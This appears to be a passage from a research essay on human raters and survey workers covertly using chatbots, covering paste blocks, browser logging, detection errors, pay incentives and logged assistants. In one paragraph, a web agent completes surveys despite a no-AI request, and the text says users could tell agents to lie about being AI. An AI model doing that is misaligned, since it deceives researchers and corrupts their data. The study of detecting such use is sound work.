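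The block should work even less well for ratings. A rater who enters −2 has nothing to paste, and she can send a chatbot a screenshot of the two replies. Veselovsky and colleagues noted in 2023 that newer tools could read images or work on selected text without any copying. The block also prevents raters from copying for legitimate reasons, such as to search for a quoted claim or run a piece of code.

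Xu and Malkin tested a similar block in a survey about drones and privacy. They recruited 250 people in July and August 2025, in five groups of about 50. On Prolific, one group took a five-minute version of the survey, another took a ten-minute version, and a third took the five-minute version after being asked not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk, one group took the five-minute version normally and another took it with copying and pasting disabled.

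With pasting blocked, 29.4% of the Mechanical Turk participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, probably because participants had disabled the script that blocked pasting and recorded typing. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% may still have used an LLM. The figure was 83.7% in the unblocked group, but the two can't be compared directly because the usual detection method depended on pasting. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave copying and pasting enabled and record it.

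### Watching the browser

In the other four groups, Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words of outside text. They also flagged anyone who pasted something for every open question, and anyone who admitted using an LLM. These criteria flagged 8% of the people who took the short survey on Prolific, 2% of those who took the longer one, and nobody in the group with the request. The fall from 8% to zero is a difference of only four people and could be chance.

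None of the five flagged people on Prolific admitted using an LLM, although they were told that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% said they had used one. Most of them had already been flagged for pasting, but some may have been clicking at random.

Xu and Malkin could not independently verify who had used an LLM, so they compared other possible signs with their own flags. Participants who switched browser tabs at least as many times as there were open questions were more likely to be flagged, and this sign matched the flags for 79.9% of participants. That is little better than assuming that nobody used an LLM, which would have matched the flags for 77%, because only 46 of the 199 participants were flagged.

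The flagged participants also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, with 67.4% answering correctly compared with 90.9% of the rest. Current chatbots answered it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used an LLM for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. If raters do this, a chatbot could write a polished justification for a score given by someone who barely read the replies. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants were on Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the unflagged participants were on Prolific, so the difference may have more to do with the platforms than with LLM use.

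Browser logs would be less useful for detecting chatbot use in rating tasks than in surveys. A rater who gives only a score might copy the replies out and paste nothing in, so the log would contain only half of the pattern that Xu and Malkin relied on. Copying or pasting alone is weak evidence, since 30.7% of their participants did one or the other at least once. A written justification gives the company more to examine, but only if the rater pastes it.

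Xu and Malkin also tested AI agents that can fill in a web form by themselves. In February 2026, they ran agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity 90 times each. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude agent refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts. When the agents finished a survey, they nearly always reported that an AI had filled it in. A written request may therefore stop some agents even if it has little effect on their users. However, a user could tell an agent to lie, and agents change quickly.

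### When the accusation is wrong

As prevention reduces chatbot use, a flag becomes weaker evidence that a worker used one. In the earlier example of 1,000 summaries, workers had written 70 of the 340 flagged ones themselves, or 21%. If a ban halved chatbot use, they would have written 85 of the 220 flagged summaries themselves, or 39%. If only 50 of the 1,000 summaries came from a chatbot, the share would rise to 68%.

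When Veselovsky and colleagues ran GPTZero on the summaries from their prevention experiment, it gave a different result from their own classifier on about one in seven. If a company punished workers based on one detector's results, the choice of detector would determine whether the workers who submitted those summaries were punished.

Human readers are also fallible. Two researchers in the drone study separately rated how likely each person's answers were to come from an LLM. They suspected six people whose browser records showed nothing unusual, most of them on Prolific, where the answers were generally better. They did not suspect 11 others whom the browser rules had flagged. Xu and Malkin attribute the pattern to the difference in quality between the platforms. Readers who expect AI text to be polished may suspect people who write well.

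Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed LLM use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, seven withheld payment and 13 took no action against workers. Most of the signs these researchers relied on, such as an AI-like style, can't be verified. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that penalties based on such signs are ethically doubtful and may discard valid data.

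A worker whose task is rejected can lose far more than the fee for that task. The drone survey was open only to workers with an approval rate above 98%, and on Mechanical Turk they also needed at least 100 approved tasks. Someone with exactly 100 approvals would no longer qualify after three rejections. Contractors who train AI systems can lose their jobs, and under the rules that Cox reported, reviewers don't tell them why they are suspected, which makes it hard for them to defend themselves.

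Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected of using LLMs. Their approach suggests that a company can reasonably leave a doubtful rating out of a dataset on fairly weak evidence, since a worker who has already been paid loses nothing, but that taking away her pay or her account requires much stronger evidence. Xu and Malkin think Prolific's rules lead researchers to report too little, so they want platforms to make reporting easier and give reports real consequences, while keeping safeguards against abuse. Those safeguards would need to be good, since a false report would follow a worker to every other employer on the platform.

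### Paying raters to take care

Instead of punishing suspected cheats, a company can pay more for careful work, if it can measure care. In the model used in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a rater judges a share *η* of her pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The company checks some of her answers against a second answer to the same pair. The two answers agree with probability

(1 + *c* · *η*) / 2,

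where *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how informative the check is.

The second answer often comes from an expert, in which case *c* is small if reasonable people disagree. Suppose that on every pair, 70% of careful people, experts included, would choose the same reply. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling the two raters apart with reasonable confidence would take about 6,000 checks. By the study's calculations on three real datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater. For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, and the company might do just as well to pay the experts to do the rating.

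The alternative is to give the rater some pairs twice and check whether her answers match. If a careful rater contradicts herself on only 1% of repeats, one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs does so on 11%, and about 40 repeats are enough to tell them apart. The 1% figure may be too optimistic, given how often Ghafouri and colleagues found raters giving very different scores to similar items. If careful raters contradicted themselves on 20% of repeats, the company would need about 300 repeats.

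*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares a fixed bonus for passing a consistency threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the share of consistent answers. Under both schemes, the company does worse than it would if it could observe care directly, partly because raters want compensation for the risk of losing money through bad luck. With *n* checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under proportional pay, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), under the bonus. Doubling the number of checks from 100 to 200 would halve the shortfall under proportional pay and reduce it by about a third under the bonus. These results come from theory and simulations, and no real raters worked under either scheme.

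The model leaves out chatbots. A rater who copies a chatbot that gives the same answer both times is perfectly consistent, so under proportional pay she would earn slightly more than the most careful person, for much less work. A scheme meant to discourage random clicking could therefore pay raters to use a chatbot. The peer-prediction score developed by Zhang, Pang and colleagues would reduce that reward, because it gives no credit for agreement that a chatbot's label explains. Nobody seems to have tried basing pay on it.

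### Letting raters use AI

In Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues required raters to check facts with a search engine and to check code by having an LLM run it. The raters still made the final decision. Each pair also came with LLM-written notes on the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, and what to look for.

To find out whether this help was useful, they had the same raters label three sets of similar pairs, each with a different amount of help. They then trained a reward model on each set and averaged each model's scores on several benchmarks.

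| What raters had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Model before the new ratings | 71.0 |
| Conversation and replies only | 71.4 |
| The same, with LLM-written notes | 72.1 |
| The same, with notes, search and LLMs | 74.2 |

Before the test, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided ratings. The 2.1-point difference between the last two rows is harder to explain that way. This experiment is close to the one McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive, since it trained models on ratings made with and without help. It compared only reward models, not finished assistants, but it is good evidence that permitted AI help can improve training data.

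The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from chatbots, because raters had access to both chatbots and web search. One of the benchmarks, RMB, uses ratings by GPT-4 that people verified. Raters could consult GPT-4o, so some of the gain may come from their choices matching those of a related model. The project used fewer than 20 trained raters, including some of its researchers in the later stages. A large crowd paid by the item might follow the rules less faithfully.

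People still seem to have added something that LLMs couldn't. In a separate comparison, human filtering of the new data improved the reward model by 2.3 points over the starting model, while filtering by LLMs alone improved it by only 0.1.

In the experiment, Liu and colleagues knew which group was allowed to use chatbots. But they describe no log of individual chatbot use in their rules, so we can't tell how often raters overruled the chatbot. Allowing chatbots removes raters' reason to hide their use, but the company learns little more about individual ratings than it would under a ban.

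The LLM-written notes had drawbacks of their own. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that making raters follow a guideline for each pair may leave out minority preferences. In 12.6% of 500 sampled cases, reviewers also disagreed with the notes' label for whether the question was objective. That label mattered because LLMs checked the replies to "objective" questions before raters saw them.

### A design made of tested parts

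A company could permit AI assistance and keep the records that the Skywork project lacked. It could build an assistant into the rating page and store what the assistant showed for each pair. Where the rater's own opinion matters, the page could require a first answer before offering help. After each batch, the company could ask the rater whether she used any other AI tool and what for, having promised in her contract that the answer won't affect her pay or future work.

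About 200 of the pairs contain planted flaws, some with a false comment from the assistant, to test whether raters examine the help or just accept it. Raters judge another 1,000 randomly chosen pairs without assistance, and the company uses this audit sample to correct the rest. The correction fails if raters secretly use a chatbot on these pairs too, so strict supervision is most worthwhile here. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, and propose that platforms offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams. Limiting these measures to a tenth of the work, with extra pay, would be cheaper and less intrusive than watching everyone all the time.

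| Part | What the company learns | Main cost | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied and logged assistant | Which ratings had its help | Building it, and raters' privacy | With planted flaws and an unassisted group |
| Disclosure without penalty | A minimum for other AI use | Paying for some copied work | With requests not to use AI, hurdles and browser records |
| Planted flaws | Whether raters check the help | Writing convincing flaws | With a supplied assistant |
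| Unassisted audit sample | How far the help moves ratings | Slower, supervised work | As a comparison group for assisted raters |

Saunders and colleagues tested three of these parts together. They gave some raters logged critiques of deliberately flawed summaries and gave others no help, but they used the unassisted raters only for comparison. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed the statistical correction for AI predictions, but none of the studies described here used it to correct the ratings of people with an AI assistant. Recchia and colleagues came closest to the supervised part of the design. They supplied AI help, forbade other chatbots and had participants record their screens.

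Disclosure is the least certain part. Both Veselovsky et al. and Xu and Malkin asked about LLM use only after tasks for which they had supplied no AI help. Raters who are allowed to use one tool may be more honest about using another. None of these studies tested that possibility, or all four parts together.

As a further check on the audit sample, a company could include pairs that popular chatbots are known to judge wrongly, much as McAleese and colleagues had raters plant bugs that an existing critic had missed at least once. If auditors made the chatbots' mistakes much more often than people did under close supervision, the company would know that the sample was contaminated. It couldn't accuse any particular auditor, since people make some of the same mistakes on their own.

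### Would raters give up their own chatbots?

Raters who are given an assistant may keep using their own chatbots alongside it. Many raters want to save time, and a private chatbot can name the better reply in seconds. But in several of the earlier experiments, the supplied help made raters no faster or even slowed them down.

Protecting the ratings also conflicts with giving raters convenient assistance. Among the displays for fact-checkers, quotes without a verdict avoided over-reliance, but a rater in a hurry wants the verdict. If the company adds a verdict to compete with private chatbots, it brings back over-reliance.

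The company has a better chance of replacing covert chatbot use among raters who want something other than speed. A translator or a grammar checker on the rating page would serve someone who struggles to explain her scores in English. A program that points to the relevant guideline, without comparing the replies, could reassure someone who is afraid of making a mistake. For raters who are mainly short of time, hourly pay would address the motive more directly than any assistant.

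A company could measure whether the supplied tool replaces private chatbots. It could give the tool to a random half of its raters, then estimate outside chatbot use in each half with a list experiment, in which no rater has to admit anything individually. The difference between the halves would be the tool's effect on outside use.

### Logs as surveillance

Recording how people work is intrusive even if its purpose is to protect data. Xu and Malkin told participants in advance that they would record typing, clicks, mouse movements and IP addresses. They warn that collecting unnecessary data raises privacy concerns, and that screen recording is even more invasive and can be circumvented.

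A log of the supplied assistant covers less because it records only what happens on the rating page. It could still show a manager which words a rater didn't understand and how often she needed help. If she thinks she could lose her job over this, she has a reason to take her embarrassing questions to a private chatbot. The log would then miss those questions, and the company would have caused the hidden use it wanted to prevent. Veselovsky and colleagues likewise warn that stricter measures may make workers less willing to admit LLM use.

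The company therefore has its own reason not to use the logs in decisions about pay and dismissal. It could remove names from the records before giving them to analysts, and delete the text of conversations once it has classified the kind of help. Raters can't easily check that it does so. Many work for an outside contractor, which would have to make the same promise because it decides who stays on the project.
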